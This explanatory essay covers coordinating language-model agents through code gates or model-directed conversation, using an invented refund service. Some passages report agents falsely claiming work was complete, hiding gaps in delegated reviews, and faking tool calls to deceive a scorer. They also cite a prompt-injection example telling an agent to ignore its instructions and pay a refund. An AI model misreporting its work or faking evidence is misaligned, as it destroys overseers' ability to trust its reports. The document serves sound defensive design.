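# Deterministic and model-directed coordination of language-model agents

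## The two designs and the ways an agent can break a protocol

A large language model is a program that takes a text and produces a likely continuation of it. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop with tools. The model receives its instructions and a record of the run so far, outputs a request for an action, and receives the result. This repeats until some condition ends the run. *Building effective agents*, a 2024 guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes agents as "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

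The tools are ordinary functions that, for example, look up an order, send an email or pay out money. A model can only request a function by writing a tool call, which is a structured block of text that names the function and the values to pass to it. The program around the model then either runs the function or rejects the call.

Several agents working on one task need a coordination protocol, a set of rules about who may send which message, when, and what changes as a result. Each participant is called a node, a term from distributed computing, the study of many machines working together. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) finds that field's old problems again in teams of agents. A protocol can be code that rejects anything the rules don't allow, or a paragraph of English in each agent's instructions, which the agent will probably follow.

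### A refund service

Take an invented online shop that handles refunds with three agents. Intake reads the customer's message and opens a request for a particular order. The Verifier compares the request with the shop's records and decides whether the order qualifies. The Payer calls the payment tool. The shop wants three things to be true:

- **Invariant 1:** no payment without a verified order.
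- **Invariant 2:** at most one payment per order. (A real shop would allow partial refunds. This one does not.)
- **Progress rule:** every request ends as PAID, REFUSED or ESCALATED within a time limit, where ESCALATED means that a human takes over.

An invariant is a statement about the shared state that must hold at every moment. The shared state here includes the payment records and the task state, which lists each step as open, blocked, done or cancelled.

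Refunds are a fair test because they require both judgment and bookkeeping. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval among the decisions that suit an agent, since it involves exceptions and context. But the shop can look up whether it has already refunded an order.

### Who decides what happens next, and who decides what takes effect

Two questions separate the designs. Who decides what happens next? And who decides whether a proposed action takes effect?

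In a deterministic design, ordinary code answers both. A coordination layer sits between the agents and their shared state, messages and tools. It calls Intake, then the Verifier, then the Payer. Each agent returns a proposal, which is a structured request for an action. A part of the layer called the gate uses fixed tests to accept or refuse each proposal. Only an accepted proposal commits, which means it changes the shared state.

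In model-directed coordination, language models answer both questions in natural language. A manager agent reads the conversation and asks the Verifier to look at the order. The manager reads the reply, concludes that the order seems fine and tells the Payer to pay. The payment tool runs because the Payer called it. According to *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026), a model in such a system controls which tools are used, in what order, and when to retry or stop.

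The industry's terms mostly depend on the answer to the first question. Anthropic calls a system a "workflow" if predefined code paths run it and an "agent" if the model directs its own process. OpenAI explicitly excludes from "agent" any application in which the model does not control the workflow. Neither definition specifies what has final authority over a payment, so it is best to use "agent" for any node built on a language model, whatever controls it.

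Many real systems mix the two designs. In *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026), a model chooses the next action, but code decides whether it takes effect. The model must express the action as a typed candidate, which a guard then checks against the protocol, the budget and other conditions. The check and the commit must also refer to the same version of the state. Otherwise, another payment could go through after the Payer's request passes the check, and the request could then commit based on a fact that is no longer true.

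The opposite mixture is easier to miss. Popular frameworks let a developer draw the workflow as a graph, and code then enforces the order of the stages. But as *StateGate* (2026) points out, these frameworks rely on the agent's own report of whether a stage is complete. In the refund service, code would call the Payer only once the request's status was VERIFIED, but it would set that status because the Verifier said so. The workflow would look deterministic on a diagram, yet Invariant 1 would still depend on a model's report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), discussed below, gives good reason to worry about this arrangement.

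The two designs can be divided more finely. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) contrasts Magentic-One with StateFlow. Magentic-One is a team of agents whose orchestrating model keeps a ledger of the task and rewrites it in prose. StateFlow instead uses a finite-state machine written by a developer (a fixed list of states and the permitted moves between them), and the current state determines the prompt and the permitted tools.

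*Building an internal agent* is an engineer's account of a system at Imprint that can use either design. One of its tasks was to find pull requests (proposed code changes) in a chat channel and mark the merged ones. A model with tools did this well, except that it sometimes marked unmerged requests, which colleagues then stopped looking at. The engineer added a setting that lets a reviewed script direct the work instead, using the same tools and calling a model where needed. Even when the model directed the work, ordinary code loaded the approved tools and stopped runs that used them too much, but it did not check whether the marked requests had been merged.

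### Safety, liveness and success rates

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties of a program, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985) formalized this distinction in *Defining Liveness*. They model an execution as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated if the program stops, and a property $P$ as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its executions are in $P$.

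$P$ is a safety property if, for every execution $\sigma$,

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the execution and $\beta$ is any continuation. In words, each violation happens at an identifiable point, and nothing that follows can repair it. Both invariants are of this kind. Once a second payment for the same order has gone out, getting the money back does not make it true that the shop paid at most once.

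$P$ is a liveness property if

$$\forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

where $\alpha$ is any finite beginning. However badly things have gone so far, the good thing can still come. "Every request eventually ends" is a liveness property, and so no finite amount of waiting can refute it. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

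Strictly speaking, the shop's progress rule is a safety property, because it has a time limit and a missed deadline is a violation that occurs at an identifiable moment. Code with a clock can therefore enforce it. When the limit arrives, the coordination layer marks the request ESCALATED, whatever the agents are doing. The rule's purpose is still progress, because without such a rule, a service that never pays anyone would satisfy both invariants.

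A service that escalates every request on arrival would satisfy all three rules, because the rules cover only what the service must never do and when it must finish. They don't cover its success rate, which is the share of deserving customers who get their money without a human's help.

A guarantee holds in every run if its stated assumptions are true. Suppose every payment passes through one gate, the gate handles proposals one at a time and refuses any order for which it has already released a payment, its records survive, and the bank carries out each instruction once. Then Invariant 2 holds, because no output from any agent can cause a second payment. A success rate is measured over a sample of runs, such as 1,000 trials in which the shop saw no double payment. Even if those trials were independent and typical of later use, the result would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level,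 with a true double-payment rate as high as about three in a thousand. A new model or a new kind of customer could also change that rate.

Schneider's 1990 tutorial, *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, makes the same distinction. He calls a system "t fault tolerant" if it meets its specification provided that no more than *t* of its components become faulty during the period of interest. He notes that this definition makes the assumptions explicit, while a figure such as the mean time between failures does not. The algorithm in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* is an example. It runs copies of a service and provides both safety and liveness if at most $\lfloor (n-1)/3 \rfloor$ of $n$ copies are faulty, and safety requires no assumption about how fast messages travel. Failure statistics still matter because, as Schneider says, designers typically use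 them to choose *t*.

The case for letting code run the process often starts from compounding error. If a model makes each control decision correctly with probability $p$, and errors are independent, then all $n$ decisions in a run are correct with probability $p^n$. For 100 decisions, that is about 37% at 99% accuracy and about 90% at 99.9%. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) concludes that the failure is structural and that giving loops and branches to a model is a category error. That seems too strong as a forecast of performance, since agents can read tool results and correct some of their mistakes, and many slips do no harm. It does hold for guarantees, because a better model raises $p$ but still doesn't ensure that every run is correct. Code can guarantee only what someone has managed to write down as a rule, and no such rule can tell whether a customer's complaint is sincere.

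### Five faults

A guarantee has to say which misbehaviour it survives. Five faults cover most of what can go wrong at a node.

| Fault | In the refund service | Nearest classical name |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or silence | The Verifier never answers | Crash or omission failure |
| Malformed output | The Payer's request has no order number | Response failure |
| Acting out of turn | The Payer asks to pay before the Verifier has finished | State-transition failure |
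| Well-formed but false report | The Verifier reports a check it never made | Value failure |
| Deliberate sabotage | A hijacked Intake sends two nodes different versions of one request | Byzantine failure |

Crashes and omissions are the mildest ways an agent can break a protocol. In lecture notes from the University of New South Wales, a crashed server halts but "works correctly until it halts", and an omission failure is a failure to respond to requests. These failures are hard to detect because, as Schneider points out, a state machine cannot distinguish a crashed client from a very slow one, so in practice somebody has to pick a time limit. An agent can also fail to report one thing while still communicating about others. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), compliance with a duty to report reached 99.0% when the report was due in the final reply, but only 43.7% and 57.4% for two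 kinds of report due during the task.

Malformed output is the easiest fault to catch, since software can detect it immediately by checking the message against a schema, which describes the fields a message must have. The classical catalogue of faults in Wismüller's *Distributed Systems* has no separate entry for malformed output, which would count there as an incorrect response.

Acting out of turn is a little harder to detect, because the message itself may be valid. According to *LLM-as-Code*, a model in charge of a loop over several web pages typically fails by fetching the first page again, skipping the fifth or stopping early. Code can catch these errors if it keeps the task state. Schneider gives an example from decades before language models, a lock that any client could release, including one that did not hold it. He fixed it by ignoring release commands from everyone except the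 holder.

The false report passes both tests because it has the right fields and comes from the right node at the right moment. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how often this happens in tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark that compares the final state of a database with the state the task required. One airline agent announced a $686 refund that did not appear in the database. Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed. In the airline and retail tasks, 45 to 48% of the failures ended with the agent claiming success. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently, the figure was 3%. This contrast is suggestive, but Advani concedes that it rests on a single domain with 15 cases.

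Asking agents to report their status in a typed field instead of a sentence does not help. Advani also examined AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks in which agents record "success" or "fail" in a database. In 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, from older models such as GPT-4o, agents recorded "success" 75.8% of the time. Having a second model read the transcript helps very little. On tau2-bench, none of five judge models, tested with several prompts, scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, where guessing scores 0.5. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as a sign of completion.

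Newer models still report skipped work as complete. Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files that fitted comfortably in their context windows, and used the tool calls to check which files each agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though reading a single line counted as opening it. The agent claimed that the review was complete in 52.8% of those incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding, so these rates may not hold for every job. Requiring the agent to delegate to subagents improved coverage, but when a delegated review was still incomplete, the agent failed to disclose the gap 83 to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Handing work to another node may even make false reports more likely. In *The Unreliable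 Progress Bar*, withdrawing a needed tool and assigning the unfinished step to another system raised false reports of completion from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the step was equally unfinished in both cases.

Language models characteristically report that a task is done when it isn't. A conventional server that breaks tends to stop or return something visibly wrong. A model's basic skill is producing text that looks right in its context, and at the end of a task, that text is a report of completion. Training may make the problem worse. Smyth and colleagues suggest that it rewards the appearance of completion without reliably distinguishing it from actual completion, though they did not test this.

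There is no settled name for this fault. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats wrong answers as "crash faults" because they are not adversarial, so it needs only $2f+1$ agents to outvote $f$ bad ones, rather than the $3f+1$ needed in the Byzantine case. In the classical sense, a crashed node stops responding and never gives a wrong answer, so the label is more reassuring than it should be. Majority voting copes with non-adversarial errors if they are scattered, but copies of one model may well make the same error together.

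The classical term "Byzantine" fits sabotage exactly. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes an army whose generals must agree on a plan by messenger, while traitors among them may do anything, including sending different messages to different colleagues or none at all. A Byzantine node may behave in any way, so the class also includes agents that make false statements in good faith. A defence against traitors therefore also covers honest mistakes, but it requires more resources than a defence against mistakes alone. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) separates the motives by classifying agents as reliable, faulty or adversarial, as well as honest or Byzantine.

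An agent can break a protocol without starting out hostile. OpenAI gives the example of a customer whose message tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and refund 1,000 dollars. An Intake agent that obeys is, to the Payer, a traitor. Agents have also falsified evidence without an outside attacker. Smyth and colleagues describe an incident, investigated by the evaluation group METR, in which OpenAI agents that expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts experimented with tampering. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls. To prove that the Verifier looked up an order, the refund service needs a receipt, meaning evidence that comes from the order database itself and that the Verifier cannot write.

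## How models coordinate by conversation

Teams that coordinate by conversation rarely have such receipts. For example, the Verifier sees what the order database returned, but the Payer sees only what the Verifier wrote about it. The rules are also text, so the protocol the team follows depends on how the agents interpret them. Four arrangements are common, and they differ mainly in which text contains the rules and which agents can read it.

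### A lead model that delegates

Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* (June 2025) describes one example, the system behind Claude's Research feature. A lead agent reads the question, writes a plan and creates subagents, which search different parts of the topic at the same time. Each subagent has its own context window (the text a model can read at once) and sends back a summary of its findings. The lead agent combines these summaries and decides whether to search further.

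The protocol is partly in the lead's standing instructions and partly in the brief that the lead writes for each subagent. ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude*, a summary of the project, reports that vague briefs led subagents to repeat each other's searches or leave gaps. A good brief states the goal, the output format, the tools to use and where the task ends. The programmer Simon Willison noted that, early on, the lead also created 50 subagents for simple queries. Anthropic addressed such problems mainly by rewriting the prompts, though code could have capped the number of subagents.

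When one agent delegates a task to another, neither can easily spot a misreading of the request. Suppose a customer of the refund service has bought two kettles and wants a refund for the second. The manager asks the Verifier to check "the kettle order". The Verifier checks the first order and reports, truthfully, that it qualifies. The Verifier never saw the customer's message and the manager never saw the records, so neither has reason to object when the shop refunds the wrong order.

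OpenAI offers the same arrangement as a service in 2026. Its *Multi-agent* documentation, whose examples use GPT-6 Astra, describes a main agent that can create subagents, message them, wait for them and interrupt them. Ordinary code carries out these actions and limits how many subagents run at once, by default to six. The model decides what to delegate, how many subagents to use, and how to interpret the results. The documentation warns that a completed "wait" action does not mean that the subagent finished its task. It advises developers to keep short tasks and dependent steps in the main agent, and says that agents editing the same files must coordinate their changes.

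### Handoffs

In a handoff, an agent passes the conversation to another agent and stops taking part. OpenAI's *Orchestrating Agents*, the tutorial that accompanied a sample library called Swarm, implemented handoffs using routines and tool calls. A routine is a list of steps in natural language, together with the tools they need. To hand off the conversation, an agent makes a tool call, and the surrounding program swaps in another agent's routine and tools while keeping the message history.

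The agent handling the conversation has the rule for when to transfer it in its instructions, so only one agent applies the protocol at a time. This suits work with self-contained stages, such as triage followed by billing. But Vaughan (2026) points out in *Codex Management Agents* that the original agent loses track of the conversation after a handoff.

Suppose the customer writes, "Your colleague already approved this." Intake treats that as verification and transfers the conversation straight to the Payer. The Payer receives the whole history, including the sentence that misled Intake, and Intake no longer follows the case. With a manager, at least one agent would still be following it. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends starting with one agent where possible, because splitting the work too early adds prompts and approval points without necessarily improving anything.

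### A group chat with a chosen speaker

AutoGen, a framework that Microsoft researchers released in 2023, popularised the group chat, in which all the agents share one transcript. After each message, a manager model reads the transcript and a short description of each participant, then chooses the next speaker. Current frameworks have similar methods. LlamaIndex, for example, lets an orchestrating model choose the next agent by calling it as a tool.

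The protocol is now in the role descriptions and the transcript. If the manager picks the Payer too early, the Verifier can see the mistake and object. This is an advantage over handoffs, but the Verifier can object only if the manager gives it a turn.

A shared transcript can also spread mistakes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes case studies of teams that estimated probabilities for prediction markets. In one, agents criticised each other's estimates and abandoned a correct minority view under pressure to agree. In another, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

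### A plan kept as prose

In Magentic-One, Microsoft's 2024 team of agents, an orchestrating model keeps a prose ledger of known facts, guesses and a plan. After each step, it answers a set of questions about whether the task is finished, whether the team is repeating itself and who should act next. If progress stalls for too long, it rewrites the plan. Anthropic's lead agent also saves its plan to memory, so the plan isn't lost if the conversation outgrows the context window.

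Here the protocol is a ledger that changes during the work, and an agent that misreads it may write the mistake back into it. Suppose the ledger contains the entry "order verified, pending photo of the damage". The orchestrator shortens this to "order verified", and the Payer, which never saw the earlier wording, pays. Such a mistake can remain in the ledger after the conversation that produced it has ended. But a human can find out what the team is working from by reading a single document.

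### The case for conversation

Some tasks can't be planned step by step in advance. Anthropic gives the example of research, where what to look up next depends on what the last search found. On its internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. The team did especially well on questions that split into many independent searches, such as naming the board members of a long list of companies.

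Some of that gain probably came from processing more text. ZenML reports that the amount of text processed explained 80% of the variance in performance, and that the system used about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as an ordinary chat. The extra expense may be acceptable to a buyer who cares about the answer and not the price.

Conversation also lets models handle requests that don't fit a predefined form. A customer who writes "the blue one was fine but my sister's never came" has given no order number and may have two complaints. A model can work out what to ask the customer, rather than rejecting the message for a missing field as code might. It can also correct a misunderstanding partway through, for instance by interrupting a subagent that has started on the wrong order.

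Developers don't have to write a protocol in advance. They can describe the roles in English, watch what happens and edit the description. *Multi agent*, a documentation page for OpenAI's developer toolkit, calls orchestration by a model "powerful" but says that orchestration by code is more deterministic and predictable in speed, cost and performance. One of its suggestions combines the two by having a model sort the request into a category and code pick the next agent based on that category.

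Finally, a conversational team can improve when its models do, without anyone changing the code. *AgentWebBench* (2026) tested seven models on web tasks in which a user's agent had to get information from other agents, each responsible for one website. This often worked worse than searching all the content centrally, but the gap narrowed with larger models and could reverse on question answering.

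### What goes wrong

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced MAST, a catalogue of failures that much of the later work uses. With six expert annotators, they studied transcripts from seven frameworks, including Magentic-One and AG2, a descendant of AutoGen, and sorted the failures into 14 modes. The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). A language model labelled most of the 1,642 transcripts in the full dataset.

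The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, but these rates can't be used to rank them because the benchmarks differed. Problems with system design made up 44.2% of the failures, misalignment between agents 32.3%, and missing or faulty checks 23.5%.

The most common failure mode was repeating a completed step, at 15.7%. Another 12.4% of failures came from agents not recognising when to stop, 2.8% from losing the conversation history and 2.2% from restarting the conversation. Judging by their descriptions, these four modes, about a third of the failures, were errors in bookkeeping, which ordinary code does well. Code would help less with the 13.2% in which an agent's action did not match its reasoning, or the 6.8% in which an agent should have asked for clarification and didn't.

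ChatDev, one of the seven frameworks, simulates a software company. Clearer role instructions raised its success rate on a programming benchmark by 9.4 percentage points, and a redesigned workflow raised it by 15.6, but most of the tasks still failed.

MAST describes failures without a comparison group, so it can't show that a single agent or a coded workflow would have done better on the same tasks. It also covers only some of the failures that occur in practice. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) found that 63% of the failure episodes it collected from GitHub fell into types with no MAST counterpart, though MAST distinguishes coordination failures more finely. The types of failure also depend on who owns the agents. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), step repetition and lost history presuppose a shared process, so when each agent keeps its own context, they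 do not arise and other failures take their place.

Newer models fail less often in these ways. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents diagnosing faults and found that Gemini 3 Flash had consistently fewer failures than the other models tested. The remaining failures can be easy to miss. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that wrong runs often finish without any hard error signal.

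### Teams without a lead

In *AGENTSNET*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents can organise themselves. They placed the agents in a network where each could write only to its neighbours. The agents all sent their messages at the same time in each round, and gave their answers after a fixed number of rounds. They knew the goal but had to work out a method together.

The five tasks are standard problems in distributed computing. The agents had to elect one leader, agree on 0 or 1, pair up with neighbours, choose groups so that no two neighbours shared one, or pick a minimal set of coordinators so that every link had one on at least one end. A run succeeded only if the whole network's answer was valid.

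In networks of 4 to 16 agents, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 80% of the instances. Its agents almost always agreed on 0 or 1, but they found a valid grouping only 62% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only model tested on larger networks, and its success rate fell steadily as the networks grew, to close to zero at 100 agents.

The transcripts suggest some reasons why teams failed to coordinate. Some teams agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. In others, agents assumed a strategy from the start and never told their neighbours. Agents generally accepted what their neighbours told them, including false claims about the shape of the network. Some agents also noticed a conflict between two others' choices and helped them resolve it.

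Leader election shows how a known protocol can make coordination reliable. Each agent can repeatedly pass on the alphabetically first name it has heard, starting with its own. Once the messages have had time to cross the network, exactly one agent has heard no name earlier than its own, and that agent is the leader. The experiment allowed more than enough rounds for this, so a few lines of code would succeed every time if every agent followed them and no message got lost. The models' success rates ranged from 19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

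All these models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and the newer ones were already much better. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 48% of all instances, and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 69%. But even if agents get good at inventing a protocol, it is odd to ask them to when textbooks already describe it.

### When a team beats a single agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with teams given the same tools, prompts and computing budget, a comparison that MAST lacks. The study covered 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

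There were four kinds of team. Independent agents did not talk to each other, and the system joined their answers. Centralized teams had an orchestrating model, decentralized teams debated as equals, and hybrid teams combined the two. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and how much better or worse the best and worst teams did relative to it.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
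|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralized) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralized) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

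On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied so widely that the average is nearly useless. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another read the news. In the Minecraft tasks, by contrast, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the ingredients and craft the item. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

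These results are compatible with Anthropic's 90.2% gain. Kim and colleagues held every system to an average of about 4,800 tokens per trial, so each message between agents left fewer tokens for the task, while Anthropic's team had no such limit.

The study's main finding is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The evidence for this is mixed. The rule was right for 15 of the 16 pairings of a model with one of the two software benchmarks, bug fixing and command-line work. But in the statistical model, the term for this effect (single-agent success multiplied by team size) does not clearly pass the stricter tests. Single-agent success alone does pass, but that could just mean tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for several. If the threshold is real, it is a reason to doubt that better models will favour teams, since a better model also improves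 the single agent.

Readers may also mistake the study's error "amplification" figures, 17.2 times for independent teams and 4.4 times for centralized teams, for an argument in favor of a strong orchestrator. The figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not how often the systems fail. The teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's, and amplification did not significantly predict performance once the researchers controlled for other factors.

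More elaborate conversation brought more coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. The rate was 1.8% in centralized teams, 3.2% in decentralized ones and 12.4% in hybrids. These rates can't be used to compare conversation with a coded protocol, because the orchestrators were also language models.

### The arithmetic of twenty handoffs

Errors compound over handoffs as they do over other control decisions. If a job takes 20 handoffs and the agents follow each one correctly with probability 0.98, independently of the others, all 20 go right with probability $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$, so about one job in three contains at least one mistake.

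Errors probably aren't independent, since copies of one model can fail together and the experiments above show agents adopting each other's mistakes. This can raise the share of runs with no errors. With a 2% error rate at each of 20 handoffs, that share could be as low as 60%, if no run had more than one error, or as high as 98%, if all the errors occurred in the same 2% of runs.

When agents check each other's work, they catch fewer mistakes if they tend to make the same errors. Suppose three agents each miss a certain kind of mistake 2% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it in 8 cases out of a million. If they have the same blind spot, all three miss it 2% of the time.

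Repair also changes the sum. Let $p$ be the chance of an error at each of $n$ handoffs, and $d$ the chance that some agent catches and fixes an error before it does harm. If both are constant and errors are independent, the chance that no error survives is

$$\bigl(1-p(1-d)\bigr)^n$$

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses similar assumptions to bound how much a central checker can reduce failures. If agents repair 80% of errors, the refund team's 67% rises to 92%. An 80% repair rate may be optimistic, since Kim and colleagues found that teams whose agents checked each other's work had 22.7% fewer factual errors on average. That figure applies to whole tasks, but if checking reduced errors at each handoff by the same proportion, the 67% would rise only to about 73%.

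A checker can also persuade an agent to replace a correct step with a wrong one. Even a checker that fixes 80% of errors would add more errors than it fixed if it made more than about 1.6% of correct steps wrong.

Other evidence suggests that agents are poor at repairing mistakes and misunderstandings. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied agents debating in rounds and reports that the main problem is often the failure to correct a mistake, rather than the mistake itself. Agents kept their answers even after receiving corrections or new evidence. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), common problems in failed runs included agents giving their partners incomplete information and moving without confirming a puzzle's layout, although they could have asked.

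The debate study also found that better evidence reduced failures, while restructuring the team mostly changed how it failed. For the refund service, this suggests showing the Payer the order record itself before adding another agent to discuss it.

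## Checking a proposal before it takes effect

A Payer that has read the order record can still ask for the wrong payment, or ask for the right one twice. In a deterministic design this does less harm, because the Payer cannot move money. It can only hand a proposal to the gate, which follows a fixed procedure:

1. Parse the text into a data structure.
2. Check it against the schema.
3. Check that this agent may ask for this action.
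4. Check the action's preconditions against the current version of the state.
5. Commit the change, along with a record of what the gate is about to do.
6. Run the side effect, here the bank transfer, with an idempotency key (a label that makes a repeat harmless).
7. Store the receipt that the bank returns.

If any of the first four steps fails, the gate refuses the proposal and the state stays as it was. Abebayew (2025), in *The Gatekeeper Knows Enough*, writes this as a single rule. In simplified notation, with $s$ for the current state and $a$ for the proposal, the next state is

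$$s' = \begin{cases} \text{apply}(s,a) & \text{if } \text{valid}(a,s)\\ s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Abebayew's agents work on code, where the usual alternative to this gate is to let the model write and run commands. An agent behind the gate can only request a file deletion by filling in a field, and trusted code decides whether and how to carry it out.

When the guard in *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* rejects a proposal, it returns the condition that failed and the relevant facts, which the agent can use in its next proposal.

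### What a schema establishes

Suppose the Payer writes:

```json
{"action": "pay_refund", "order": "5512", "amount_cents": 4000, "read_version": 7}
```

The schema for this action requires exactly these four fields. The order must be a string of four digits, and the amount must be a whole number between 1 and 50,000. If the Payer writes "forty dollars" or leaves out the order, the gate needs no information about refunds to refuse the proposal.

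Constrained decoding prevents most of these errors while the model is still writing. A model produces text one token at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then picking one. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that could not lead to a valid output and rescales the rest. If $x$ is the text so far and $A(x)$ is the set of tokens that still allow a valid ending, the new probability of a token $t$ in $A(x)$ is

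$$p'(t \mid x) = \frac{p(t \mid x)}{\sum_{u \in A(x)} p(u \mid x)}$$

and every other token gets zero. After `"amount_cents":` the model can write a digit but not the start of "forty". The finished output therefore fits the schema, unless the model hits its length limit halfway through. The gate should check the schema anyway, since a hijacked node may not be using constrained decoding at all.

The rescaling can force the model to guess. Suppose the customer never gave an order number. Without the schema, the model might put 90% on writing "unknown", 6% on a number starting with 5 and 4% on one starting with 7. The schema rules out "unknown", so the other two probabilities become 60% and 40%. The model will now always supply an order number, and the gate receives a well-formed proposal containing a made-up number instead of a malformed one that code would catch at once. A sensible schema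 lets the model report that information is missing, for example through a `need_information` action that contains a question for the customer.

Matching the schema doesn't prove that order 5512 exists, that it belongs to this customer, that the kettle cost $40, or that the proposal came from the right agent.

### Whether this agent may ask

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes an architecture called Agentic Redux, in which agents propose changes and a meta-agent accepts or refuses them. Despite its name, the meta-agent is ordinary code that works through a checklist. The type system rules out nonsensical combinations, such as submitting a verdict where a proposal belongs. It does not check whether an action belongs to the role of the agent proposing it, so another part of the architecture must do so. In the refund service, for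 example, `pay_refund` is well-formed even when Intake proposes it.

A list of permitted actions for each agent is enough for simple cases. The gate must identify the agent from the connection that delivered the proposal, because any agent can write "from: Payer" in a message.

Permissions can also shrink during a run. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a monitor whose state is the set of tools that an agent may still use. The monitor allows or denies each request and may revoke a tool after the agent reads untrusted text. For example, Intake might start with permission to change a customer's bank details and lose it after opening the customer's message. This rule doesn't depend on recognising malicious messages, so an attacker can't get around it by rewording one. However, Intake also loses the tool after reading a harmless complaint.

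### Two payments from version 7

A payment has three preconditions: the order is verified, the shop has not already released a refund for it, and the amount is no more than the customer paid. The gate has to check these against the state itself rather than a model's summary of it, for the reasons that the "pending photo" entry illustrated.

A model may take seconds or minutes to answer, and the state can change in that time. Each commit therefore gives the order's record a new version number, and each proposal includes the version that the agent read.

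Suppose the shop runs two copies of the Payer, and a glitch assigns order 5512 to both.

| Event | Version | Payments released | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer A and Payer B read the order | 7 | 0 | Both see VERIFIED |
| Payer A proposes a payment, citing version 7 | 7 → 8 | 0 → 1 | The gate commits |
| Payer B proposes a payment, citing version 7 | 8 | 1 | The gate refuses: out of date |
| Payer B reads the order again and proposes a payment, citing version 8 | 8 | 1 | The gate refuses: already released |

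The last row shows that the precondition, not the version check, ultimately protects Invariant 2. Payer B can always read the new version and try again, and then only the precondition stops it.

The version check catches changes to information that the agent considered but the gate doesn't test. Suppose the customer says that a replacement kettle would be fine after all, and Intake records this as version 8. A payment proposal based on version 7 could still meet every coded precondition, though the customer no longer wants the money. The version check sends it back to be reconsidered. It will also send back some proposals that were fine. To limit this, each order should have its own version number, because with one number for the whole shop, every sale would invalidate every pending refund.

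*Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* permits either handling proposals one at a time or checking again if the version has changed, so that the check and the commit apply to the same version. Many databases offer the second method as a conditional write, which, for example, sets a record to version 8 only if it is still at version 7.

Separate version numbers can miss a conflict when a rule covers several records. Sterling describes two agents that share a budget of $100,000. Agent A may spend $45,000 and Agent B may spend $60,000, and each sees only its own records. Either purchase fits the budget alone, but together they come to $105,000. Database researchers call this write skew. Version numbers on the two agents' own records wouldn't catch it, because neither agent changes the other's records. The budget needs its own record, which the gate checks and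 updates with every purchase.

Sterling came across the problem in medical billing. An Arizona health programme covers up to three detailed drug tests in 90 days for patients who have been abstinent for more than 90 days, but only one a week for patients in their first 30 days. In Sterling's example, a patient in the 90-day group tests negative on a detailed test on March 23. On March 26 a cheaper test detects opioids, and the clinic orders another detailed test to confirm the result. The positive result moves the patient into the one-a-week group, so the programme won't pay for the second detailed test. A billing agent that still has the old group on file would wrongly conclude that the test is covered.

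### Paying once over an unreliable connection

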